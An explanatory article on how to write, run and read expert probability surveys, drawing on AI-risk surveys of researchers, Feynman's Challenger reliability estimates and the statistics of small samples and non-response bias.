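No format for expressing probabilities is clearly best. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends giving chances below 1% as frequencies, and using the same total for all of them because readers can mistake 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500. But people must be able to picture that total. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical specialists struggled to imagine a hundred patients with a rare cancer, and experts would hardly find it easier to imagine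 a thousand possible futures for humanity. When the same specialists marked several probabilities on one line, they tended to space the marks to look neat.

For a small poll, it is reasonable to ask for a percentage, say that decimals are welcome and show one or two equivalents, such as 0.1% for 1 in 1,000. The answer box must accept small numbers. A slider that moves in whole percentage points rules out any answer between 0 and 1%. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* lists such a slider among its study's limitations. With enough respondents, the organiser can give each format to a random half and publish both medians.

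### The greatest worry and the likeliest danger

Two surveys can seem to contradict each other when they measure different things. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports a University College London survey in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. Both this result and AI Impacts' 5% median can be true.

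The London team had no ready-made list of AI researchers, so it collected the names of 165,226 authors from an online archive of papers, covering January 2020 to February 2024, and emailed 99,516 of them, chosen at random. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024, in English only, and respondents were unpaid. The team analysed the 4,260 completed questionnaires from people who had given consent. About 77% of these respondents worked in universities or research organisations, 81% were men, and together they reported working in 92 countries.

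About 87% of the researchers thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, while 9% thought the risks were greater. In a 2023 survey of the British public, the figures were 57% and 28%. The two groups agreed much more about specific harms. Both most often picked disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime from a list. Two-thirds of the researchers said that the creators of AI systems should be held responsible for their effects, and only a quarter would let companies train models on any publicly available text or images. About half thought that artificial general intelligence was inevitable.

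The 3% comes from a separate, open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", which drew 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting the answers with software but found the results unhelpful, so they sorted them by hand into 51 categories, with up to three for each answer. The largest categories were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 people.

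That figure partly depends on how the team divided the categories. The team counted alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified fears about safety (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk. AI Impacts' question, by contrast, covered both extinction and permanent and severe disempowerment. All five categories together make up at most 12% of the answers. The true total for catastrophic worries is probably lower, since some answers fell into several categories and others had little to do with catastrophe. For example, one respondent under "advanced AI" only called artificial general intelligence the most interesting topic.

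Even so, the great majority named something else. This is compatible with a 5% median because a ranking of worries is not an estimate of likelihood. Suppose 100 researchers all give a 5% chance of extinction from AI and a 99% chance that criminals will use AI for large-scale fraud. Ninety-seven name fraud, because it is already happening, and three name extinction. The survey of worries then gives a figure of 3% for extinction, while the survey of probabilities gives a median of 5%. If all 100 had put the chance of extinction at 0.1%, the same three might still have named it, because it would be so much worse than fraud. The share who name a risk is therefore very weak evidence of how likely the group thinks it is.

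A 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so anyone who believed the 5% figure and ranked dangers by expected deaths would almost certainly name extinction. Most respondents didn't, so they evidently think the chance is smaller, rank their worries in some other way, or weren't thinking about extinction when they answered.

Open questions favour whatever comes to mind first. Rethink Priorities (2024) makes this point about a poll in which the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning group, asked people to name the three most likely causes of human extinction by 2100. About 7% of American and 11% of Dutch respondents named AI. Open questions stop people from ticking a danger they first heard of from the list, but they miss real concerns that don't come to mind at once.

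In the subtitle of *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, a member of the London team, answers "Our survey suggests not." That conclusion is too strong, because researchers can be very concerned about several things and the question let them give only one.

O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities at all. They argue that this treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, hides how uncertain and divided they are, and leaves no room for people who would describe the risks differently. Grace answers that decisions about AI already rest on guesses about the future. A government that chooses between rushing a technology and regulating it is guessing how large the benefits and harms will be, and the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Researchers'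 forecasts also disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace accepts that these forecasts are only rough estimates.

A median quoted by itself hides disagreement that a full set of answers, from near zero to above 50%, would show clearly. The exact numbers also depend on the wording of the question. AI Impacts gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question at random, and in 2023 two had a median of 5% and one had 10%. The higher figure came from the version limited to extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, which should be less likely than extinction or disempowerment from AI by any route. An organiser with room for two questions can ask what worries respondents most before asking for the probability of extinction, so that the second question doesn't influence answers to the first.

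### Conditional questions

A forecast of an AI catastrophe depends on both how fast AI will progress and how dangerous that progress would be. Researchers can separate the two with a conditional question, in which respondents assume something and give a probability on that basis. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel conditional questions using two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The outcome was again an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period.

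| Catastrophe by | Median expert, if progress is slow | Median expert, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median expert's estimates were 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. To combine them into one overall figure, a reader has to decide how likely each scenario is. Ignoring anything in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance gets 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6% by 2100, while someone who gives it an 80% chance gets 8.4%. They agree about the danger in each scenario and disagree only about the speed of progress. A headline such as "experts see a 10% chance of AI catastrophe" would leave out the condition and report an estimate that the median expert did not give.

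The answers also do not quite imply that slowing AI down would cut the risk to a fifth. A world with rapid progress probably differs in other ways, for example because governments made less effort to restrain AI companies. An expert who allows for this will give the rapid scenario a higher number, so the gap between the two scenarios can be larger than the reduction in risk from slower progress alone.

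The institute also asked about catastrophes from any cause, and the median estimate for 2100 with rapid progress was 15%. It then calculated the share of this total that each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and roughly 30% with slow progress. Calculating the share for each person is better than dividing one median by the other, because the two medians may come from different people.

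### How a summary can change the question

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's first report on its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. But the experts had estimated what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose "rapid progress" as the best match for what had happened. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) pointed out the mismatch. Similarly, forecasting that a candidate will get 55% of the vote is different from giving them a 55% chance of winning.

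The difference can be large, as a slightly simplified example from titotal's *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* shows. An expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. She expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't, so she should expect an average vote of 0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20%, or 35%. If she answers the question correctly, the report's wording presents 35% as her chance of rapid progress, when it is actually 23%. Her best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The institute penalised the square of the error, which makes 35% best, but if it had penalised the size of the error itself, she should have answered 20%.

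Few people do this arithmetic in the middle of a long survey. The question and its scenarios took up three and a half pages, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. The institute corrected the report to state that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose "rapid". But nobody knows how many respondents gave their own probability of rapid progress instead, so the correction may still misdescribe some answers.

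The institute had a sensible reason for the odd wording. In 2030 people may still argue about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. Karger also pointed out that each of the report's main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepts both points and suggests asking experts two questions, an unscored one about their own probability and a scored one about the panel's vote.

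Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario included a good deal of progress, such as household robots that can load a dishwasher, so respondents who expected less had no option that described their view. One of the report's authors replied that they could still choose "slow" as the best match, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This is a reasonable defence of how the panel voted, but the lowest option can still influence what people regard as normal. An option for almost no change would have been easy to add.

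A reader can catch many such errors by comparing the summary with the original question in the questionnaire. A change of unit, such as from "percentage of panellists" to "chance", is a reliable warning sign.

### Testing a draft

Before sending a question out, the organiser should be able to answer these:

- Could two people disagree later about whether the event had happened?
- How bad must it be, over what period and by whose count?
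- When does the period start and end?
- What should respondents assume, and will the published result repeat that assumption?
- Is the answer a probability, a ranking or a share of people?
- Can someone enter a number below 1%, or choose an option for hardly any change?

A draft can pass all of these and still confuse people, so it is worth testing on a few people first. Grace and her team had test respondents take the AI Impacts survey while explaining aloud how they understood each question and were working out their answers. Even five testers will catch most of the worst faults. If 30% of people would misread a question, the chance that at least one of five testers will misread it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. For a mistake that only 10% would make, the chance is 41%, so it is worth testing important questions again with new people.

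People who test the question before the poll should resemble those who will answer it, because a virologist and a civil servant will misunderstand different words. Testers should restate the question in their own words before answering, then answer it again with one detail changed, such as an end date of 2100 instead of 2036. A tester who gives the same number both times may have a good reason, but more often has overlooked the change.

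## Asking a few specialists informally

Once the question is ready, an organiser who has no list of the field can still put it to ten or twenty specialists. Even four answers can be revealing. In 1986 the physicist Richard Feynman helped investigate the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after a seal failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had written alarmed letters about the seals, yet senior NASA managers said they had known nothing of the problem. On a visit to the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, Feynman decided to find out whether engineers and managers differed as much in their views of the shuttle's main engines.

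### Written answers before discussion

Feynman (1987) recalls that he had hoped to meet the engineers alone, but managers came too, with a 123-page presentation. After two hours, he asked whether engineers and managers disagreed about the engines as they had about the boosters. A manager named Lovingood said of course not, since he had trained as an engineer himself. Feynman then gave each person a piece of paper and asked for the probability that a flight would fail because of the engines.

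The three engineers each put the chance of failure at about 1 in 200 in their written answers. Lovingood wrote that he could not quantify it and described how NASA determined reliability. When Feynman pressed him, he said he was 100% confident in the engines, then subtracted "epsilon", a mathematician's word for a tiny amount, and finally put the chance of failure at 1 in 100,000. That was about 500 times lower than the engineers' estimates, although Feynman had heard that there was no disagreement when he asked the same people aloud.

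The engineers had to commit to their estimates before they heard their manager's number. An organiser can get the same protection by emailing each specialist separately and sharing no answers until all have arrived. Discussion is still useful afterwards, and a formal panel includes it, but only the first answers show what people thought on their own.

Lovingood's first reply was in effect a refusal, and it was informative. Organisers should record each refusal and the reason for it, because "I don't give probabilities", "my employer forbids it" and "the question is silly" mean quite different things. They should also record who never replied, so they can later estimate how much the missing replies might matter.

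The slips of paper came from one room, and other engineers disagreed with the three at Marshall. *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, Feynman's appendix to the official report on the accident, lists further estimates for the engines. Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne, put the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, while an independent engineer who advised NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 reasonable. The appendix gives the Marshall engineers' estimate as 1 in 300, slightly lower than the figure in Feynman's later account. Anyone who quoted the slips as the opinion of "engineers" would have missed that engineers' estimates differed by at least a factor of 100. Managers and engineers also did not disagree everywhere at NASA. Feynman found that the two groups communicated well about the shuttle's computer systems.

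The appendix's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle from any cause range from about 1 in 100 per flight, from working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, from management. NASA flew 110 more shuttle flights after Challenger and lost one, Columbia, in 2003. The chance of losing at least one shuttle in those 110 flights was 67% if the risk per flight was 1 in 100, and about 0.1% if it was 1 in 100,000. Over the whole programme, NASA lost two flights out of 135, or about 1 in 68.

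This record is strong evidence against the managers' figure for the whole shuttle, but it provides little evidence about the estimates on the slips of paper, because the main engines caused neither disaster. If the engineers' 1 in 200 was right, there was still a 58% chance of 110 flights without an engine disaster.

### Finding people in every camp

Feynman already knew which groups he wanted to compare. In an unfamiliar field, the organiser should first list the camps, meaning groups of specialists that tend to disagree with each other. Review articles, conference programmes and published arguments are good places to find them. For a question about pandemics, the camps might include epidemiologists, public health officials, virologists who consider experiments on dangerous viruses necessary, and virologists who want to ban some of those experiments.

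The organiser then approaches at least one person in each camp, choosing people who do not work together and did not train together, and asks each to recommend someone else. Social scientists call this snowball sampling. It finds people who are not on any list, but people tend to recommend their friends, so it helps to ask each person for someone who disagrees with them.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) recruited participants in this way for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. In August and September 2025, they interviewed 25 people about AI that can do AI research, which might lead to an "intelligence explosion" in which each generation of AI builds a better one, faster than before. They found seven participants by searching the literature for both critics and defenders of the idea, eight through conference workshops, and ten through professional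 contacts and participants' recommendations. They asked participants to suggest people who might see the matter differently. The participants were seven researchers at frontier AI companies, four who had left such companies, nine academics, three people from elsewhere in industry and two from nonprofits.

Asking whoever is nearby is easier, but it can produce a very different answer. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson, a former AI researcher, began asking experienced people he met at conferences, talks and private events how far their own subfield of AI had come in the previous twenty years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. *AI Progress Estimate* gives his own guess of 5–10%, followed by other people's answers, which he added until 2017. Most of those answers also fell between 5% and 10%. Exceptions included an expert on natural language, who said 20%, and one on robotic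 grasping, who said less than 1%. Specialists in constraint satisfaction, a type of puzzle-solving, said machines had passed human level two decades earlier.

A subfield that covers 5% of the distance in 20 years needs another 380 years at the same speed. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* applies the same calculation to a larger survey from 2016, in which machine learning researchers estimated their subfield's progress since they had joined it. ("HLAI" stands for human-level AI.)

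| Who answered | Number of people | Median years from 2020 to human-level AI, at constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's contacts | About 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, at least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, at least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 |
| 2016 survey, less than 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 |

Seniority seems to explain much of the gap. Hanson spoke only to people with two decades in their field, who had seen both slow and fast years. But the eight most senior people in the 2016 survey still implied a much shorter wait than his contacts did, though with so few people this could be chance.

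In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, Grace (2015) suggests other explanations. Hanson may have happened to ask people who work in slow subfields or are hard to impress. He also asked in conversation, and the answers agreed with his own view, so he may somehow have prompted people to be modest or to agree with him. He did not ask everyone exactly the same questions. According to AI Impacts, six of his contacts gave no answer on whether progress was speeding up, possibly because he never asked them. An organiser can avoid most of these problems by sending everyone the same written question and not sharing their own opinion.

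Hanson asked about each subfield as people had defined it twenty years earlier. This guarded against hindsight bias, since people could otherwise redraw a subfield's boundaries around the work that went well.

The extrapolation was a bigger mistake than the sampling. The computing power available to AI researchers had grown roughly a thousandfold in the twenty years before Hanson began asking. Another 372 years of growth at that rate would multiply it by about 10⁵⁶, which is physically impossible, so it was never realistic to assume the same speed for four centuries. If progress compounds, the last 95% can also go much faster than the first 5%. A field that is 5% of the way there and doubles its distance every four years will arrive in about 17 years, not 380. In 2012 the most impressive demonstration Hanson saw was a program that wrote sentences about short videos, and human judges rated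 only 27% of those sentences true. AI models now describe videos routinely. The answers Hanson collected were therefore poor evidence about future progress, even though his contacts may well have judged past progress correctly.

### How much a dozen answers can show

Suppose an organiser asks five specialists for the chance that a pandemic will kill at least 10 million people in the next ten years, and they answer 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. If the organiser drew the five at random, each had an even chance of being above the field's median. The chance that all five were above it is (1/2)⁵, or 1 in 32, and the chance that all five were below it is the same. The probability that the median lies somewhere between the lowest and the highest answer is therefore

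1 − 2(1/2)⁵ = 93.75%.

This holds whatever the spread of opinion in the field. But the range from five people is very wide, from 0.5% to 30% in this example. It also locates only the median, and many specialists will hold views outside it. On average, the lowest and highest of n random answers enclose (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the field, which is two-thirds for five people and 90% for twenty. With twenty answers, the organiser can set aside the five lowest and the five highest, and the field's median will still lie within the range of the remaining ten about 96% of the time.

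Small samples are also good at showing that a view exists. If one specialist in ten thinks a danger is far greater than in the standard textbook account, the chance of finding at least one of them is 88% when talking to twenty specialists chosen at random, and 65% when talking to ten.

They are much worse at measuring how common a view is. Say that 9 of 12 specialists put the chance of the pandemic at 5% or more. The sample share is 75%, and the usual textbook formula gives a 95% interval of about 51% to 99%, which seems to prove that a majority of the field agrees. But that formula is unreliable for small samples. A better one, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, includes every true share that would make the observed result reasonably likely. If p is the sample share, n the number of people and z = 1.96, the interval is

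(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

For 9 out of 12, the interval runs from about 47% to 91%, so the true share could be slightly under half. Even if all 12 had agreed, the interval would have started at 76%.

Referrals weaken the evidence further, because people who recommend each other tend to think alike. If the 12 came in three referral chains of four, and any two answers within a chain had a correlation of 0.5, two people from the same chain would agree 75% of the time in an evenly divided field, compared with 50% for two people from different chains. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect, which is 1 + (m − 1)r for chains of m people with correlation r. Here it is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5. Dividing 12 by 2.5 gives 4.8, so the sample provides about as much information as five independent people would, and the Wilson interval widens to roughly 33%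 to 95%.

Shorter chains help a lot. With six chains of two and the same correlation, the design effect is 1.5, so the 12 people provide as much information as eight independent respondents. Nobody can measure the correlation reliably from three chains, so the organiser should calculate the interval with a low value and a high one to see how much it changes.

All of these intervals allow only for chance. They assume that the organiser drew people, or at least whole chains, at random, which almost never happens in informal polls. If half of a field holds some view, but three-quarters of the people at a particular conference do, asking 12 attendees will probably give too high a share. Asking 100 is more misleading in one respect, because the narrower interval makes a biased result look precise. If 75 of them hold the view, the interval is 66% to 82%, which excludes the field's true share of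 50%.

### Two polls of the same community

Two small polls about AI show how much results can depend on who is asked and how the questions are worded. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The first question asked how likely the future was to be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had done too little technical AI safety research. The second asked how likely the same outcome was because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answers were 20% and 30%, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

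The year before, another team had polled 75 people from many of the same organisations about existential catastrophe due to AI. The median answer was 10%, even though the question also covered deliberate misuse of AI, which should have pushed the answers up. The answers were probably lower than in Bensinger's poll partly because fewer respondents worked at MIRI, whose staff are unusually pessimistic. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 people who named an employer in Bensinger's poll but only 1 of 43 in the earlier one. Those five gave an average of 80% on Bensinger's second question, and without them the overall average drops from 40% to about 35%.

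The answer format may also have mattered, as it did for the forensic clinicians. The earlier poll offered 14 options below 10% and only two above 90%, while Bensinger let people write any number. His respondents also knew that he thought the risk was high. Nobody can say how much each difference contributed, but a reader who had seen only one of the polls would have had no reason to expect the other's results to be three times higher or lower.

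Bensinger's poll was much better at showing the range of opinion. Answers ran from around 1% to around 99%, though outsiders often treat this community as having one opinion. The comments also showed that people had read the questions differently. One person who answered 50% to the second question said their answer would be more like 15% on a narrower reading.

The poll also cast doubt on a prediction Bensinger made in 2017, that at least 80% of the AI safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than a 10% chance to something close to his first question. In the poll, 11 of the 19 respondents from those organisations (58%) did so. The Wilson interval for that share is 36% to 77%, so chance alone does not easily explain the shortfall. Opinion may have shifted since 2017, or the more worried researchers may have been less inclined to reply, but Bensinger took the result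 as a sign that he should have been less confident.

### Reasons behind the answers

Long conversations are most useful for collecting explanations. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 people for 40 to 60 minutes each, and 20 of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This result should not be reported as "80% of AI researchers", because the recruiters looked for people who had written about the subject or thought hard about it, and 157 of the 182 people they invited did not take part. The researchers do not claim that there is a consensus.

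The figure also sounds more alarmist than the conversations did. In 16 of the 25 transcripts, the participant doubted explosive growth on technical grounds, for example because computing power or data might run short. Someone can consider a development very dangerous and still doubt its most extreme version, and a single tick-box wouldn't show this.

Researchers at the AI companies mostly saw a clear path to automating their own work, while academics more often expected major obstacles. Participants offered several explanations. A researcher who had left one of the companies said that staff there had watched the technology improve first-hand and seen earlier objections proved wrong. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that academics who do see such a path leave universities to join the companies, and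 that the companies need to impress investors.

Company staff's forecasts deserve extra weight if the staff know more, but less weight if the companies mostly attract people who already believed in rapid progress, or reward staff for expressing that belief. Twenty-five interviews cannot settle which explanation is right, but they suggest specific questions for a larger survey, such as whether staff held the same views before they joined.

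The contrast itself is less secure than the explanations, because it rests on seven people in one group and nine in the other. Suppose six of the seven company researchers (86%) expected a clear path, but only four of the nine academics (44%) did. If affiliation made no difference and the ten who expected one were distributed at random among the 16 people, at least six of them would still be in the company group 12% of the time. The real contrast is more believable than this calculation alone suggests, since participants on both sides described the same divide among their colleagues.

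Turning conversations into counts adds another source of error. In the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to keep the most capable research systems increasingly to themselves. In the main text, only half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such systems internal, and another six gave mixed answers. The two counts may follow slightly different definitions, but a reader who wants a percentage has to choose between 68% and 50%. Field identified the themes alone, and an AI model, Claude, sorted the transcripts into categories for the charts. Having a second person sort the transcripts independently would have shown how often such judgements differ. An organiser who plans to publish a count should ask a direct question and let participants choose their own category.

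### Publishing the method with the number

People can keep citing even a very casual poll for years if it produces a memorable number. In July 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom passed a questionnaire around a conference in Oxford, asking participants for their best guesses about disasters before 2100 (*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, 2008). The median estimate for human extinction from any cause was 19%. The highest medians for individual causes were 5% each for molecular nanotechnology weapons and superintelligent AI, followed by 4% for war and 2% for an engineered pandemic. The median for a natural pandemic was 0.05%.

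The short report does not state how many people answered. Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt" and explained that they had left out blank answers, although some might have meant zero. Suppose that 20 people return a form and 12 fill in a risk, with answers of 0.5%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. The median of those 12 answers is 5%, but it falls to 1% if the eight blanks all meant zero and are counted. A box marked "I have no opinion" would have let people distinguish having no opinion from an answer of zero.

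People have kept citing the 19% anyway. A 2018 Vox article cited the poll and gave the chance of human extinction this century as "5 to 19 percent". In 2021 Wikipedia's article *Global catastrophic risk* still reproduced the poll's table, though it kept the warning to take the results with a grain of salt. In *Extinction of the human species*, a peer-reviewed overview, ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) describes the source as a survey of "global catastrophic risk experts" and notes that its result is similar to the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in six, but warns that both figures are subjective.

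The agreement with Ord's estimate is weak support. Ord was estimating existential catastrophe rather than extinction alone, and he worked at the institute that had hosted the conference, so the two estimates are hardly independent. The conference's figures are also dated. ÓhÉigeartaigh's overview gives a whole section to AI but mentions nanotechnology only in passing, though the 2008 respondents rated the two equally dangerous. Better surveys now exist, but researchers may keep using the old number, because Beard and colleagues found that researchers in this field often rely on poorly made estimates even when sounder ones are available.

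Bensinger made his poll much harder to misuse. He published the exact questions, the dates, the groups he had contacted and an anonymous spreadsheet of answers and comments. He explained why the figure of 117 was approximate. For example, one organisation's representative had supplied a number from memory, and a colleague at OpenAI had posted the survey in a chat channel of 85 people and asked only those who fitted the description to reply. He also checked whether his fellow employees were more likely to answer. They were slightly overrepresented, making up about 15% of the people he contacted and 19% of the respondents who named an employer.

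A note of this kind need not be long. For an invented poll about the pandemic question, it might read:

> Between 1 and 19 March we emailed the question below to 18 specialists. We chose nine of them ourselves, from nine institutions and all four camps on our list, and each of the nine suggested one more. Twelve people answered, four declined and two did not reply. Of those who declined, two said they never give probabilities, one had no time and one needed an employer's permission. Nobody saw another person's answer or ours before replying. The answers ranged from 0.5% to 30%, and all twelve appear below with the reasons people gave. Nine of the twelve answered 5% or more, but we did not choose people at random, so this is not an estimate of the share of the field that would do so.

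## Allowing for the people who did not answer

Most people who receive a survey never fill it in. In October 2023 AI Impacts emailed about 20,000 AI researchers, and 2,778 of them replied, or 15% of those with a working address. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment from AI was 5%. Nobody knows what the other 85% would have said. If the people who replied were more worried than those who didn't, the 5% is too high. Statisticians call this error non-response bias.

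### How AI Impacts recruited its respondents

Grace and colleagues found email addresses for 92% of the roughly 21,800 authors at their six chosen venues. They announced the survey in advance, sent at least four reminders and paid $50 for a questionnaire that took about 16 minutes. They had first tested the payment on random groups, and those offered money replied at a substantially higher rate than those who were not. Paying more may not raise the rate further. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024), Grace recalls that she tried $100 the year before and that "if anything it lowered the response rate".

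The invitation described the survey only as being about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so people who think talk of extinction is silly had no obvious reason to delete it. But the email also named the team and linked to its earlier surveys, which had attracted a lot of attention, so some people could have guessed that it would ask about risk. Grace doubts that this mattered much. In 2022 she tried invitations with various logos, including that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the response rate before reminders was always 8–9%. She changed other details at the same time, so this was not a careful experiment. The 2016 survey is better evidence. AI Impacts was almost unknown then, yet the response rate was slightly higher and the median for extremely bad outcomes was also 5%.

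Every respondent received one randomly chosen version of the extinction question. They also all received a question with instructions to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and to divide 100% among five possible long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad.

| Question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
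| The same, through human inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same as the first, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" outcome | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

The smaller counts come from the random allocation, though some readers have taken them as a sign that many people refused to answer. On average, 96% of the people who saw a question answered it, and 95% of respondents reached the end. Grace works out a worst case, in which the least worried 5% dropped out early and the least worried 5% of the rest skipped the extinction question. The median would still be 5%, and these missing answers are a much smaller problem than the people who never started the survey.

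### Worst-case bounds

Suppose that half of the 15% who replied put the risk at 5% or more. They make up 7.5% of the whole group. If nobody among the silent 85% agrees with them, the true share is 7.5%, and if everybody does, it is 92.5%. In general, if a fraction r of the group replies and a fraction q of those hold some view, the share of the whole group that holds it is between

rq and rq + (1 − r).

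These bounds need no assumption about the people who did not reply, but they are 1 − r apart, or 85 percentage points here. A higher response rate helps less than people tend to expect. A commenter on Grace's post, lilly, pointed out that the medical journal JAMA asks for response rates above 60%. If 60% reply and split evenly, the true share could still be anywhere from 30% to 70%. To prove a majority without assumptions, an organiser might need 80% of the group to reply and 70% of those to agree, which guarantees that at least 56% of the whole group agrees.

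### The selection ratio

The extremes are hardly believable, since they require everyone who stayed silent to think alike. A more useful number is the selection ratio, w, which is how many times likelier a worried specialist is to reply than an unworried one. If the true share of worried specialists is p, they appear among the respondents in proportion to wp, and the others in proportion to 1 − p. The observed share is therefore q = wp / (wp + 1 − p), which rearranges to

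p = q / (q + w(1 − q)).

The table applies this to a survey with a 15% response rate in which half the respondents are worried.

| Selection ratio | True share worried | Worried who reply | Others who reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 60% | 12.5% | 18.8% |
| 1 | 50% | 15% | 15% |
| 1.5 | 40% | 18.8% | 12.5% |
| 2.33 | 30% | 25% | 10.7% |
| 3 | 25% | 30% | 10% |
| 9 | 10% | 75% | 8.3% |

If 30% of researchers are worried, a survey will show 50% only if worried researchers are 2.33 times as likely to reply as the rest. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, replying to lilly, argued that even a twofold difference would be surprising. The invitation did not mention risk, so worry could affect replies only indirectly, and if an indirect influence could double the response rate, many other traits should have similarly large effects. He expected a ratio of about 1.5 at most, in either direction,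 so the true share behind an observed 40% might be as low as 30% or as high as 50%.

Grace and colleagues provide some evidence on the size of such effects. They looked up public information about 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents, both chosen at random. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. These gaps are ratios of roughly 1.5. A person's job probably affects how they treat a survey email more than their opinion on something the email doesn't mention, so a ratio of 2.33 looks unlikely, though the comparison cannot rule it out.

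Another way to judge the ratio is to assume that some people refuse because they are unworried and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. These refusers would have to make up 40% of the whole group, or nearly half of the non-respondents, to bring the true share down from 50% to 30%. In 2024 Grace gave people who declined a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting long-term risks to draw attention away from other problems. Grace thinks such refusals might account for 10% of non-respondents at the very most, which would lower the true share from 50% to about 46%. But twelve answers are very little evidence, and they came only from people who chose to explain their refusal.

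The survey is stronger evidence that a substantial minority of AI researchers see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome than that the typical researcher does, since fairly modest selection could make the second claim wrong. According to Grace and colleagues' preprint, 57.8% of respondents gave such an outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were 1.37 times (57.8/42.2) as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up only half the field, and any higher ratio would put the field's median below 5%. But even if they were five times as likely to reply, 22% of the field would still give at least 5%.

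### Objections from researchers who were invited

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* includes several complaints about the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He thought many of them were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and objected that for some, respondents had to assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task. He would have preferred a careful analysis of each risk.

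Dietterich's refusal shows how non-response bias could arise, because his reason for staying away was closely related to the survey's subject. If many others did the same, the respondents would be more worried on average than those who did not answer. However, the assumption he disliked can't explain the 5% median by itself, because the three extinction questions, as the team reports them, do not require assuming that such machines will exist, and their medians are as high or higher. Some critics also take part. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did so and later regretted it because he found the extinction scenarios vague.

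Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, did not reply because she generally ignores strangers' emails that ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to answer. The citation figures suggest she was right, but Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on how likely people thought an extremely bad outcome was. Mitchell also objected that the list of venues left out conferences on AI ethics. A higher response rate would not fix that, because people who publish only at those conferences were never invited.

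Some critics distrust the survey because of who paid for it. Its funders were Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. Several of these backers have supported work on existential risk from AI. Grace answers that money for such surveys is easy to find, so she has little reason to please funders, and that much of the money is paid to respondents to reduce bias. This makes deliberate distortion unlikely, but a team that takes existential risk seriously may still attract respondents who do too.

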